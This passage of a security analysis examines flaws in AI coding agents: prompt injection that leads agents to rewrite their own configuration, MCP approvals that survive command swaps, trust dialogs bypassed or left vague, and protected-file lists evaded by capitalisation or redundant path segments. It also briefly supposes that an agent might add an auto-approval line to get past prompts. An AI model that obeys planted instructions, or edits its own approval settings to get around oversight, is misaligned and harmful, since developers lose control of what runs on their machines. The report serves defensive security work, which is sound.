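Rehberger considered the pattern common well beyond these two editors. In his Copilot post on Embrace The Red, he said he had described it a few days earlier in Amp, another coding agent. He wrote that code execution can result wherever an agent can write files and change its own configuration or other security settings, and he advised reviewers to check for this combination routinely. He preferred that a person approve each change before the agent makes it, as many other editors already allowed by showing the proposed edit first. Microsoft's September release asks for approval only for sensitive files and lets the agent write the rest freely. This keeps the agent quick but makes the safeguard depend on someone having listed the right files.

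### How much the need for a prompt injection matters

All of these attacks fail if the model ignores the planted text. Cursor's advisory on CurXecute, as SecurityWeek quotes it, describes the flaw as dangerous when "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". On this view, an attacker needs prompt injection as well as the file flaw, so the flaw's severity depends on how easily the attacker can inject a prompt.

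The official scores treat that condition inconsistently:

| Flaw | Scored by | Score | Attack complexity | User has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft | 7.8 | Low | Yes |
| Cursor MCP file, CVE-2025-54135 | GitHub | 8.6 | High | No |
| Cursor editor files, CVE-2025-54130 | GitHub | 7.5 | High | No |
| Cursor editor files, CVE-2025-54130 | NVD | 9.8 | Low | No |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws was worst. In each case, a developer has to use the agent and the model has to follow the attacker's instructions. Microsoft counted the developer's part as a required action, while GitHub did not and instead rated the attack as complex. NVD did neither for the companion flaw, so the same bug received a 7.5 from GitHub and a 9.8 from NVD. GitHub's own two scores differ because it judged CurXecute, but not the companion flaw, capable of damage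 beyond the vulnerable program.

There is little direct evidence on how often models obeyed malicious instructions. Stepankin found that models often did not follow them straight away and that an attacker needed techniques similar to those used to break a model's safety training. According to GitHub, he could still mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but he could trick it reliably too. He added that VS Code sets models to give their least random output, which makes their replies more consistent and a working injection easier to repeat.

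Others had less consistent results. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes instructions hidden in a file's name, which the security company tested with Claude Sonnet 4 in a June 2025 version of VS Code. The method did not work every time, which Tenable attributed to randomness in the model or to other protections. Rehberger tried making his planted text invisible to human readers. This worked several times, but he called it very unreliable because models often refused it and VS Code usually warned about the hidden characters. None of the three published a success rate, so these tests show that the injections were possible, but not how likely each was to work.

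A low success rate would protect a developer less than it seems to, because an attacker who leaves text in a popular repository or a public issue can wait for many developers' agents to read it, and usually loses nothing when an attempt fails. In Copilot, one success was enough to do lasting harm because the auto-approval line stayed in the project file after the conversation ended. Copilot's model had to follow the attacker's instructions twice, first to make the edit and then to request a command, whereas in Cursor the edit alone started the program.

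The Copilot flaw is not minor just because it requires a prompt injection, mainly because approval prompts exist for occasions when the model has already been misled. GitHub describes confirmation as the primary defence against both prompt injection and the model's own errors, and adds that VS Code cannot control how models treat untrusted text. The flaw let an injection run a program without the permission request that a sound client would have shown.

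An agent can also make a harmful edit without an attacker. The September release notes for Visual Studio Code cite both accidental and malicious changes to configuration files as reasons for the new confirmation. An agent that kept meeting approval prompts could, in principle, have added the auto-approval line to finish its task. No published case shows Copilot doing so, but the client had no check to distinguish such an edit from one caused by an attacker.

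The need for an injection probably helped limit real attacks. When Microsoft published its advisory, it recorded no exploitation of the Copilot flaw and rated future exploitation as "less likely", according to CIRCL. In August 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of any of the three flaws and judged that attackers could not automate attacks on them. That judgement conflicts with Rehberger's warning about a virus, though each new infection would still have required a developer to use an agent on the poisoned file. By June 2026, GCVE's page on the companion flaw listed an estimated 0.25% chance of exploitation within the following thirty days. Cursor had by then been offering the fixed version for about ten months.

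## Approvals that outlived what was approved

MCPoison, the flaw in how Cursor carried over approvals, did not depend on a model following planted instructions, unlike the Copilot flaw and CurXecute. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point demonstrated it with an MCP entry in a shared repository.

### How a harmless entry became a hostile one

Each time a developer opened a project, Cursor searched the `.cursor` folder for MCP configuration and processed what it found. It asked for approval only the first time it met an entry. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

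1. The attacker, who can write to a shared repository, commits an MCP entry with a harmless command such as `echo`, which only prints text.
2. A colleague downloads the commit, opens the project and accepts the approval prompt. Cursor remembers the entry's name.
3. The attacker commits a second change, which keeps the name and replaces the command.
4. The colleague downloads that change or reopens Cursor. Cursor recognises the name and starts the new command without a prompt.

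In the demonstration, the researchers swapped in a command that gave them remote access to the machine. Cursor ran it every time the project opened, so restarting the editor did not keep the attacker out.

The colleague did nothing careless, since the approval prompt accurately showed a harmless command at the time. The later swap was visible only in the file and the repository's history. Charikov and colleagues advise teams to review MCP configuration as carefully as source code, though a review helps only if it happens before the change reaches a branch that others use.

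Check Point's report gives the file's location as `.cursor/rules/mcp.json`, and The Hacker News repeats it. But an error message from Cursor's command-line tool, which users quote in the forum thread *MCP servers are not recognized with cursor-cli in a CI environment*, gives it as `.cursor/mcp.json`. A team checking its repositories for unexpected entries should look in both places.

### Versions, conditions and scores

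Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so users had no sign that the update was urgent until GitHub published the CVE record on 1 August. Check Point published its own report on 5 August. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the flaw affects versions 1.2.4 and earlier.

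The attacker needs write access to the victim's branch or machine, but does not need to have planted the harmless entry. An intruder could start at the third step by taking over an approved entry that an honest colleague wrote months earlier.

GitHub scored the flaw 7.2, on the basis that an attacker needs high privileges, and NVD scored it 8.8, on the basis that low privileges are enough. Their assessments are otherwise the same (GCVE, 2025). NVD's rating fits a company where every developer can push to shared branches, while GitHub's fits an open-source project where only a few maintainers can. Both organizations rated the attack as needing no action from the user, although the victim must have accepted the original entry at some point.

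CISA recorded no exploitation in August 2025, and Tenable reports that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. By November 2026, GCVE's page showed a statistical forecast of a 31.5% chance of exploitation within thirty days, higher than for about 98% of scored flaws. This is far above the June estimate for the flaw in Cursor's editor settings.

In MCPoison, a command changed after approval made the client start a different program, regardless of what any model read. Some later summaries wrongly describe it as an attack through poisoned tool descriptions. A tool description is the text an MCP server sends to tell the model what a tool does, and a poisoned one contains instructions aimed at the model. *Rug-pull after approval*, the documentation of a small scanning tool, distinguishes the two cases: the tool's scan catches a description that changes after approval, but not the changed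 command in MCPoison.

### Three ways to remember an approval

Suppose a team keeps a small MCP server in its repository that checks the formatting of documents. The entry looks like this:

```json
"format-check": {
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["tools/format_server.py"]
}
```

A developer reads it and accepts. The client now has to store something that will let it recognise the same entry tomorrow, and there are at least three candidates:

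- **Name rule:** store the name, `format-check`.
- **Entry rule:** store a hash of the name, the command and the arguments.
- **Program rule:** store a hash of all these together with the contents of the program that the command starts.

At each later start, the client computes the value again and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the server starts, and if they don't, the client asks. The outcomes for this entry are as follows:

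| What changes after approval | Name rule | Entry rule | Program rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| Someone renames the entry | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Someone replaces `python3` with another program | Starts | Asks | Asks |
| Someone points the entry to a different script | Starts | Asks | Asks |
| Someone edits `format_server.py` | Starts | Starts | Asks |
| The script downloads different code when it runs | Starts | Starts | Starts |

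The name rule interrupts the developer over a new label and stays silent about a new program.

The program rule is harder to implement than it sounds. In this entry, the `command` field names the Python interpreter, which rarely changes and runs whatever script it is given. A client that hashed only the interpreter would miss every edit to the script, so it must also identify which arguments are files and hash those. These hashes still don't cover code that the server downloads later. *MCP-38* describes an approved server that loads its main components from an outside network, where an attacker replaces them.

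Other software has long had stricter approval rules. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that package managers store hashes of a project's libraries, so a library's name is trusted only if its content matches the stored hash. Phones are less strict and prompt the user again when an app update declares new capabilities. An ordinary local MCP entry declares no capabilities, and its command runs with all of the developer's rights, so the client cannot tell a bug fix from an attack by the permissions requested.

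Name-based memory matched how MCP clients generally worked in 2025. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) found that most followed a "configure once, run always" model, in which a command in the configuration file starts at every launch without further confirmation. In 2026, Belt reported name-only approval in another vendor's client in *MCP Config Swap*. The vendor closed the report because, it said, anyone who can change a trusted project's configuration already has significant trust there.

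This objection has some merit, since a colleague who can change an MCP entry can also hide hostile code in a test that the developer will probably run. But an MCP command can start as soon as the project opens, before the developer has looked at the new commit or chosen to run anything from it. Cursor had also prompted the developer about this particular server, implying that the approval applied to the command on the screen. Cursor treated this case as a flaw and fixed it, though there is a broader dispute over whether approving a whole folder should cover its later contents.

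### Whether the fix covers a changed script

Since version 1.3, the developer has to accept or reject a modified entry before it takes effect. Check Point saw a new prompt after adding a single space, so approval no longer depends on the entry's name alone.

An added space is a good test of strictness because it is the smallest possible edit, but a space at the end of an argument becomes part of what the program receives. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns about hidden whitespace in commands and arguments, which the client passes on exactly as written. A space between two fields changes only the file's layout. Charikov and colleagues did not specify where they added the space, so their result fits a client that compares either the raw text or the values.

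Their test did not involve editing a script behind an unchanged command. The closest evidence comes from Cursor's command-line tool, whose users wanted to run the agent on build servers, where nobody is present to answer an approval prompt. In November 2025, one of them read the tool's code and worked out that it identifies an approved server by the server's name and a shortened hash. The hash covers both the path of the project folder and the server's entry, including its command, arguments and environment variables. A report on a version from February 2026, *MCP servers passed via `session/new` don't work in ACP mode*, gives the same formula.

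The hash does not cover the program's contents, so if a colleague edits `format_server.py`, the identifier stays the same and the tool will probably start the edited script under the old approval. This is an inference from the formula, not a test result, and the desktop editor may store approvals differently. On this evidence, Cursor's command-line tool follows the entry rule with one addition. Because the hash includes the folder's path, an approval in one copy of a project does not carry over to another. Codex's check on hooks also leaves out the program's contents.

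It is narrower than MCPoison was, because the attacker needs an approved entry that runs a file from the repository, while MCPoison worked with any approved entry. But the developer in the example never saw the script's contents, even at the first prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar case, in which approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. A new prompt after each edit would help little if it displayed the same command line again.

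### What asking again costs

The rules differ greatly in how often they interrupt people. A team of ten might change its MCP entry twice a year and edit the script behind it once a week. These figures are invented, but the proportion is plausible, since configuration changes less often than code under development. If every developer receives every change separately, the entry rule produces 20 prompts a year across the team, and the program rule produces 540. Nearly all of these prompts concern honest edits, so developers learn from them that the right answer is yes.

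The program rule can stop more hostile changes than the entry rule even if its more frequent prompts make developers less attentive. Suppose a share *s* of hostile changes alter the entry itself and the rest alter the script. Let *e* be the chance that a developer who sees a prompt stops a hostile change under the entry rule, and *p* the same chance under the program rule. Developers then stop *s* × *e* of all hostile changes under the entry rule and *p* under the program rule, so the program rule does better as long as *p*/*e* is greater than *s*. If half of the hostile changes alter the entry, the chance that a developer stops a change after seeing a prompt can fall by almost half before the program rule becomes the worse choice.

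Attackers would also adapt. Once they know that a client checks only the entry, they will edit scripts instead, and *s* will shrink towards zero. That favours the program rule, but the calculation omits the rule's effect on how developers treat other prompts. A developer who has learned to click through 540 prompts about a formatting script will probably click through the agent's other requests too.

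Strict matching also annoys people in smaller ways. In the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, a Cursor user complains that approving a command to show the last 20 lines of a file does not cover showing the last 25. In *MCP approval could not work on Windows*, another user reports that approvals sometimes failed to register at all, and suspects the way the tool reads the folder's path. The users with build servers wrote scripts to insert approvals themselves. One later recommended a pair of options that approve every MCP server without asking, which removes the check.

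### How closely developers read approval prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to requests as they become more frequent. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used coding agents, then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

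Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance, so care with code did not reliably extend to approvals. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). Heavier use of agents does not seem to explain this gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

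Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports. Salerno and colleagues suspect that their figure for declining care is too low, since few people like to admit to carelessness. They also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't demonstrate fatigue, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user would approve most of it too. An experiment by Yan, which they also cite, is stronger evidence. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some of those actions went beyond what the agent should have done, and in most of those cases a person had explicitly approved the action.

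People who tire of prompts often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval by the user played a part in 80 of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says the "always allow" option trades security for fewer interruptions, because each use quietly widens what the agent may do. It names screening by risk as the one approach that promises both security and fewer interruptions, since the user would be asked only about dangerous actions, but it found no commercial product using it. VS Code's "Assisted permissions" level, in which a second model decides which tool calls need a person's approval, now comes close.

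None of these studies measured what developers do when a client asks them to approve a changed MCP entry. Their results still give some reason for optimism about the entry rule, because its prompts are rare. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said they looked more carefully at unexpected requests, and a prompt about a server someone approved months ago is likely to be unexpected.

The content of the prompt probably matters as much as its frequency. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line comparisons of old and new text, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This may only be because careful people read diffs. Still, a prompt that shows the old command beside the new one lets the developer judge the change. One that shows only a familiar server name makes it easy to repeat the mistake in Cursor's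 software.

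## What a developer agrees to by trusting a repository

Workspace trust covers a whole folder, including files the developer hasn't opened, whereas approving an MCP entry covers one command, which the client can display. Vendors of coding agents treat trusting a folder as consent to everything its configuration does. Security researchers dispute this, and in 2025 and 2026 they also found agents that ran a repository's commands before the user had answered the trust prompt, or without asking.

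### What Microsoft built the question to stop

Opening a folder in a code editor can start programs as well as display files. According to VS Code's 2021 description, trusting a folder allowed tasks to run, enabled debugging, applied all workspace settings and activated all extensions. Refusing put the folder in Restricted Mode, which blocked all four. Extensions were included because many of them act on project settings. In Restricted Mode, VS Code turns off any extension whose author hasn't declared how it handles untrusted folders.

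According to the 2021 VS Code announcement, the editor wouldn't ask again once the user had said yes. The command-line agents adopted the same behavior. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI keep relying on the first yes after a later commit has changed a command in the project's configuration. This is the same flaw as MCPoison, except that the approval covers a whole folder.

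AI agents have greatly expanded what a developer permits by trusting a repository. VS Code's Restricted Mode now restricts agents and the terminal too, so trusting a folder also lets an agent read its files and propose commands to run. Microsoft's security guide for VS Code advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode and to check tasks, hooks and MCP server commands before trusting them.

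Such a check is hard to complete. Datadog Security Labs also lists skills, development-container settings, environment variables, start-up files for programming languages and ordinary executables as places where a project can influence what runs. In one of its tests, the repository contained no hooks for a developer to find, but a project setting changed the folders where Claude Code looks for programs. When Claude Code started and called Git by name, it ran a program from the repository instead. That program then called the real Git, so the session continued normally.

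### Cursor's editor shipped without the question

Cursor inherited tasks from VS Code but shipped with Workspace Trust turned off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) describes how a task in `.vscode/tasks.json` can be set to run when the folder opens. VS Code holds such a task back until the user trusts the folder, but Cursor by default ran it immediately, without showing a dialog.

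Cursor replied that users could turn on Workspace Trust and that it would publish updated security guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports that Anysphere, Cursor's developer, promised to explain its position and how to enable the feature, but did not mention changing the default.

The company had given much the same answer before. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a project setting that named a program for Cursor to start as soon as the user viewed a PHP file. Imperva found that someone had already raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023. A Cursor maintainer had answered that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could enable it. That exchange took place nearly two years before the Oasis report.

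Oasis Security's page, last updated on 1 May 2026, still described trust as off by default in Cursor. Newer versions may still have this default, so anyone using one should check the setting. The default is odd because Cursor's command-line agent does ask whether to trust a folder.

### Codex CLI read its settings from the repository

Codex CLI normally kept its configuration outside the project, in a location set by an environment variable. Many projects store environment variables in a file called `.env`. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, showed that a repository's `.env` file could point Codex to a folder inside the repository. As soon as Codex started, it read `.codex/config.toml` from that folder and ran the commands of the MCP servers listed in the file.

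Codex showed no dialog and didn't check again when a command changed, so the command swap used in MCPoison also worked on Codex. A reviewer would have had to connect two files to see the danger, one of which only set a variable.

Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in version 0.23.0 by stopping `.env` files from redirecting the configuration. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found it effective. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), published in April 2026 with a score of 9.8, lists "v0.23.0 and before" as vulnerable. The two accounts conflict on 0.23.0, but neither treats later versions as vulnerable.

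The same file can now start programs again, but only after the user trusts the project. Datadog Security Labs found in August 2026 that Codex then starts the MCP servers declared in the project's `.codex/config.toml`. Codex has a separate review for hooks, shown on a full screen at start-up since version 0.131.0, but it does not cover MCP servers. A malicious repository can therefore avoid that review by declaring a server instead of a hook.

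### Claude Code's dialog gained a warning and lost it

Claude Code showed a trust prompt for the folder from the start, but the prompt's wording and timing were a problem. The hook that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported in July 2025 was in `.claude/settings.json`, and the dialog they had accepted said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability, finished its fix on 26 August and published an advisory three days later. The fix was a stronger warning that said, among other things, that commands in the project's `.mcp.json` might run.

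Donenfeld and Vanunu thought Claude Code's new warning would make users much harder to fool, so they looked for a way to run a command without any consent. They found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, one for all servers and one for servers listed by name. Teams use these settings to give new members the same tools without setting them up. If a repository included either setting in `.claude/settings.json`, Claude Code would start the servers in `.mcp.json` before the user answered the warning. In the researchers' test, a calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog.

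Anthropic fixed this flaw on 22 September and published it as CVE-2025-59536 on 3 October. After the fix, MCP servers had to wait for the user's answer, regardless of the project's settings.

A third problem in the same settings file could expose a user's API key, the secret used to identify and bill an account, without running any program. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust question, and every request included the key. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a stolen key to access files that other developers on the same team had uploaded to Anthropic's service. By 28 December, Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from sending any requests before the user confirmed trust.

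Adversa AI adds a fourth case from March 2026, CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust dialog. It argues that Anthropic kept fixing the setting in each report without reviewing the general practice of letting repositories supply settings that expand what is allowed to run. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning, which Anthropic had added in 2025, that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP turned off. Version 2.1 replaced both with only a question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

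### What four dialogs told the user

Adversa AI's TrustFall study, published on 7 May 2026, tested what happened after the user pressed Enter at the trust dialog. In Claude Code, it used the same two files as Donenfeld and Vanunu, `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. As Anthropic's fix required, the MCP servers did not start until the user had answered the dialog, but then they started immediately. Adversa AI repeated the test in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, using each tool's own project-level MCP configuration. All four tools started the server without another prompt.

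| Tool | What the dialog says about MCP servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing | "Yes, I trust this folder" |
| Copilot CLI | Nothing | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Warns about MCP but lists no servers | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Warns about project servers and lists them by name | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, but the names it lists can be misleading. Adversa AI's example calls its hostile server "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code style, so the user needs to see the command.

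According to Claude Code's dialog, the agent will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can also read private keys or projects elsewhere on the machine.

Claude Code is much more careful with a related setting. If a project tries to switch off approval prompts for the agent's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a red warning after the trust dialog, with "No, exit" as the default. It shows no extra warning when a project approves its own MCP servers, even though their programs start without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them. That may explain the difference, but a user would still reasonably assume that a setting with no warning carries less risk.

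Adversa AI reported the problem only to Anthropic. When the test also succeeded in the other three tools, Adversa concluded that the vendors shared a convention and that separate reports made no sense. SecurityWeek quotes the company's communications adviser making the same point. The study therefore includes only Anthropic's response, and Google, Cursor and GitHub may see the problem differently.

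On build servers, Claude Code runs without a terminal, so it skips the trust dialog, and Anthropic's official GitHub action enables the project's MCP servers automatically. If an outsider proposes a change containing only a new `.mcp.json` and the build server runs Claude Code on that change, the outsider's program starts. Adversa AI tried this on its own repository and within seconds received the server's environment variables, including a secret it had planted there.

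### Commands in a repository's Git settings

Every local Git repository has a settings file, `.git/config`, which few developers open. One of its performance settings can hold a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Coding agents automatically call Git when they start, to learn which branch they are on and what has changed. Git then runs whatever command the setting contains, even if the developer never calls Git.

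On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security, a company that tests AI agents, published eight findings of this kind covering seven command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Heaton (2026) reports in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that the command ran with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the repository. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

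The attack works only if the victim receives the complete folder as files. Heaton gives a zip archive and a shared drive as examples. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* quotes Manifold's statement that "Cloning a hostile URL does nothing". Git doesn't copy this settings file between machines, so fetching later changes doesn't work either. Cloning is the most common way to get a stranger's code, but a job applicant or consultant might well be sent a project as an archive.

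A separate Manifold finding had no such limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw in the feature that gives Cursor's command-line agent an isolated copy of the project to work in. A repository cloned in the normal way could run any command before the trust question appeared. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the developer had switched it on.

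The Git problem was an old one. According to paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, Microsoft fixed it in VS Code in 2021. The code-analysis company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it reappeared in June. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated reports the vendors already had.

Accounts differ on how many of the flaws remained unpatched. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) counts four of the eight findings as unpatched at publication. Expert Insights names four agents that were still open to attack, including Codex, and a second route in Claude Code, for a total of five. The disagreement is probably about Codex, for which OpenAI published three CVE records on the same day.

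GitLab's researchers suggest that the problem keeps returning because toolmakers tend to block only the route behind their own last incident, much as Adversa AI says of Claude Code's settings. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop Git program for developers who work with AI assistants. Its makers had blocked four ways in which Git settings can start a command. They had missed a fifth, in which a second file in the project sets which files a command applies to, even though a comment in their own code mentioned the gap. The attacker's command ran when a developer looked at the changes in a file. The makers have since fixed the flaw, but GitLab says several widely used agents have others of the same class.

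### Whether consent settles who is responsible

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks its product is supposed to withstand. Adversa AI says Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for all project-level configuration, and "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to everything in it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft also cited workspace trust when they declined reports from Forever Security, a company that found ways out of the browsers built into AI coding tools.

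The vendors' argument holds only if the trust prompt appears before the configuration takes effect, accepting the prompt means consenting to whatever the configuration does, and a user who objects can decline.

**The question comes first.** In several of the cases above, this was false.

| Case | State of the trust question when the program started | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's editor, tasks | Not asked by default | None |
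| Codex CLI, 2025 | Not asked | None |
| Claude Code, MCP servers, 2025 | On screen, unanswered | None |
| Cursor CLI, isolated copies | Not yet asked | None |
| Git settings in Claude Code and Hermes Agent | Not yet accepted | None |
| Claude Code, hooks, 2025 | Accepted | Based on wording that implied a later request |
| TrustFall, four tools | Accepted | Two dialogs did not mention MCP |

A user cannot have consented to a program that was already running when the dialog appeared. Anthropic accepts this and used it to distinguish TrustFall from CVE-2025-59536. It said that execution before the dialog violates the boundary, but that when execution follows the dialog, the boundary is working as designed. The disagreement concerns only the last two rows.

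Saying yes to the trust dialog covers everything. Adversa AI doesn't contest Anthropic's right to draw the boundary where it does, but objects that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are authorising. Someone asked about trusting a folder will probably think of the code inside it, not of a program that starts at once and can read the rest of the machine.

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 supports this objection. The hook in Donenfeld and Vanunu's test ran after the user had said yes, yet Anthropic still published an advisory and rewrote the dialog. The company could answer that it broke a promise made in the old dialog, whereas the current one only omits information. But that defence assumes that a dialog's wording affects what the user has agreed to, as Adversa AI argues.

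The vendors' better argument is that a project can hide a command in many places. Datadog Security Labs thinks any list of dangerous environment variables will be incomplete, because a program can use a variable for any purpose. A dialog that lists three MCP servers might make a user think nothing else will run. Simply asking whether the user trusts the source at least doesn't suggest that anyone has inspected the folder.

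A trust prompt that may be incomplete should not claim to be complete, but that is hardly a reason to leave out information the client already has, such as the command in an MCP entry. Claude Code used to warn about such commands, and Codex already shows hooks for review.

Better wording in the trust prompt would have limits. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task. A developer who believes a project is part of a job interview may trust it just as readily when the prompt lists the commands that will run.

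Users can decline to trust a repository. Gal Weizman, who wrote Forever Security's research, told Help Net Security that everyone accepts because "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable". Adversa AI says developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. Neither offers a measurement. Whether declining makes the tool unusable is easier to check, and it depends on the product. VS Code's Restricted Mode disables or limits the agent itself, which leaves little for someone who opened the project to use an agent.

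Other products let the user do more after refusing to trust a folder. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, its coding agent Bob keeps working in an untrusted folder, but ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to its MCP servers and asks before every tool call. The code editor Zed also withholds project settings and tasks from an untrusted project. Before version 2.1, Claude Code itself let users trust a folder but leave MCP off. Refusal is therefore more limiting in some tools because of how their vendors designed them, and it is awkward for those vendors to rely on an option they have made unattractive.

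The consent argument is even weaker on build servers. The company that set up the server can fairly be held to its decision to run an agent there, but that decision did not cover the file an outsider submits later, and nobody is present to approve it.

Vendors have not applied the boundary consistently either. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rejected a report Forever Security filed on 23 July 2026 and accepted one Noma Security filed a day later, without saying how the two differed. Cursor fixed the flaw in its isolated copies within three days of Manifold's report. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning no security impact, and published no advisory, although the repository's command had run before the user was asked anything.

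## Protected-file lists and the files they missed

Even after a developer trusts a folder, the client has to decide which of the agent's edits there need permission. After the flaws of summer 2025, Cursor and Microsoft did this mainly with protected-file lists, which specify by name or path the files that the agent may not change without approval. The agent can edit the rest of the project freely, which keeps it quick. Over the following year, researchers repeatedly found ways past these guards, because the client failed to recognise a file on its list or because the list lacked a file that could start a program.

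### Why a path is not the same as a file

The path `.cursor/mcp.json` identifies the file `mcp.json` in the folder `.cursor`. A client that checks the path as text compares its characters with the entries on the protected-file list. The operating system uses the path to find the file, and several different paths can lead to the same file.

Suppose the list contains only `.cursor/mcp.json`:

| Path in the agent's request | Matches the list as text? | What the operating system opens |
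|---|---|---|
| `.cursor/mcp.json` | Yes | The project's MCP configuration |
| `.Cursor/mcp.json` | No | The same file on a standard Windows or macOS disk, a different one on most Linux systems |
| `.cursor/./mcp.json` | No | The same file, because a single dot means "this folder" |
| `notes.json`, a link to the first path | No | The same file |

The last row involves a symbolic link, a disk entry that redirects to another path. Developers use such links to reach a single copy of a file from several places.

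Each row needs a different remedy. The client can remove a redundant dot by tidying the path's text, which programmers call normalising the path. For capital letters, it must either check whether the disk treats them as distinct from lowercase or ignore case everywhere. Ignoring case everywhere is safer, because the only drawback is an unnecessary prompt on a Linux machine that has a separate folder called `.Cursor`. The client can't detect a link from the path's text, so it has to query the operating system to find where the path ends before it shows the user a prompt or writes anything.

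### Capital letters in Cursor

Cursor's guard failed in the cases shown in the second and third rows of the table. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the AI security company Lakera, was among those who reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-59944. According to Lakera, Cursor's file-name comparison was case-sensitive. If a planted instruction led the agent to write to the MCP file under a path with different capitalization, Cursor treated it as a new file and skipped the approval prompt. Windows and macOS ignore capitalization in file names by default, so the contents went into the real configuration, which Cursor then loaded. The task file in `.vscode` was vulnerable to the same trick, and paths with a redundant dot also bypassed the check.

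Cursor had supposedly fixed the problem for new dotfiles two months earlier, in version 1.3.9. A rule covering every name that begins with a dot would also have caught `.Cursor`, regardless of capitalization. The protection was therefore probably a list of exact names, though neither Lakera nor the official record describes it in enough detail to be sure.

MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting versions 1.6.23 and below, only on case-insensitive file systems. With the same version of Cursor and the same model, the same planted text could therefore give an attacker control of a Mac but not of a machine with a case-sensitive file system. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7 by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

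Cursor fixed the flaw by improving how it compared paths, without judging the purpose of an edit. The case therefore gives little support to Lakera's conclusion that guards should consider what an edit is meant to achieve as well as which file it touches. A client that tried to infer purpose would also depend on model output that an attacker may already have influenced.

Cursor's command-line agent had the same weakness in how it protected its settings file, `cli.json`. GitHub published both records on 3 October 2025. The editor's users could install version 1.7 that day, but GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) lists command-line agent versions up to and including 1.7 as affected by CVE-2025-61593 and describes the fix as written but not yet released. A year later, the page still gave only a code reference for the fix and no release number, so users could not tell from it which release was safe.

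GitHub scored the editor flaw 8.1 and the command-line flaw 7.1 because it thought only the editor flaw could do damage beyond the vulnerable program. NVD scored the command-line flaw 8.8 because it judged that the attack was simple and needed no prior access.

### Two holes in Copilot's guard

On 11 November 2025, Microsoft and GitHub disclosed two ways to bypass the confirmation for sensitive files that VS Code had introduced in September. Version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension fixed both.

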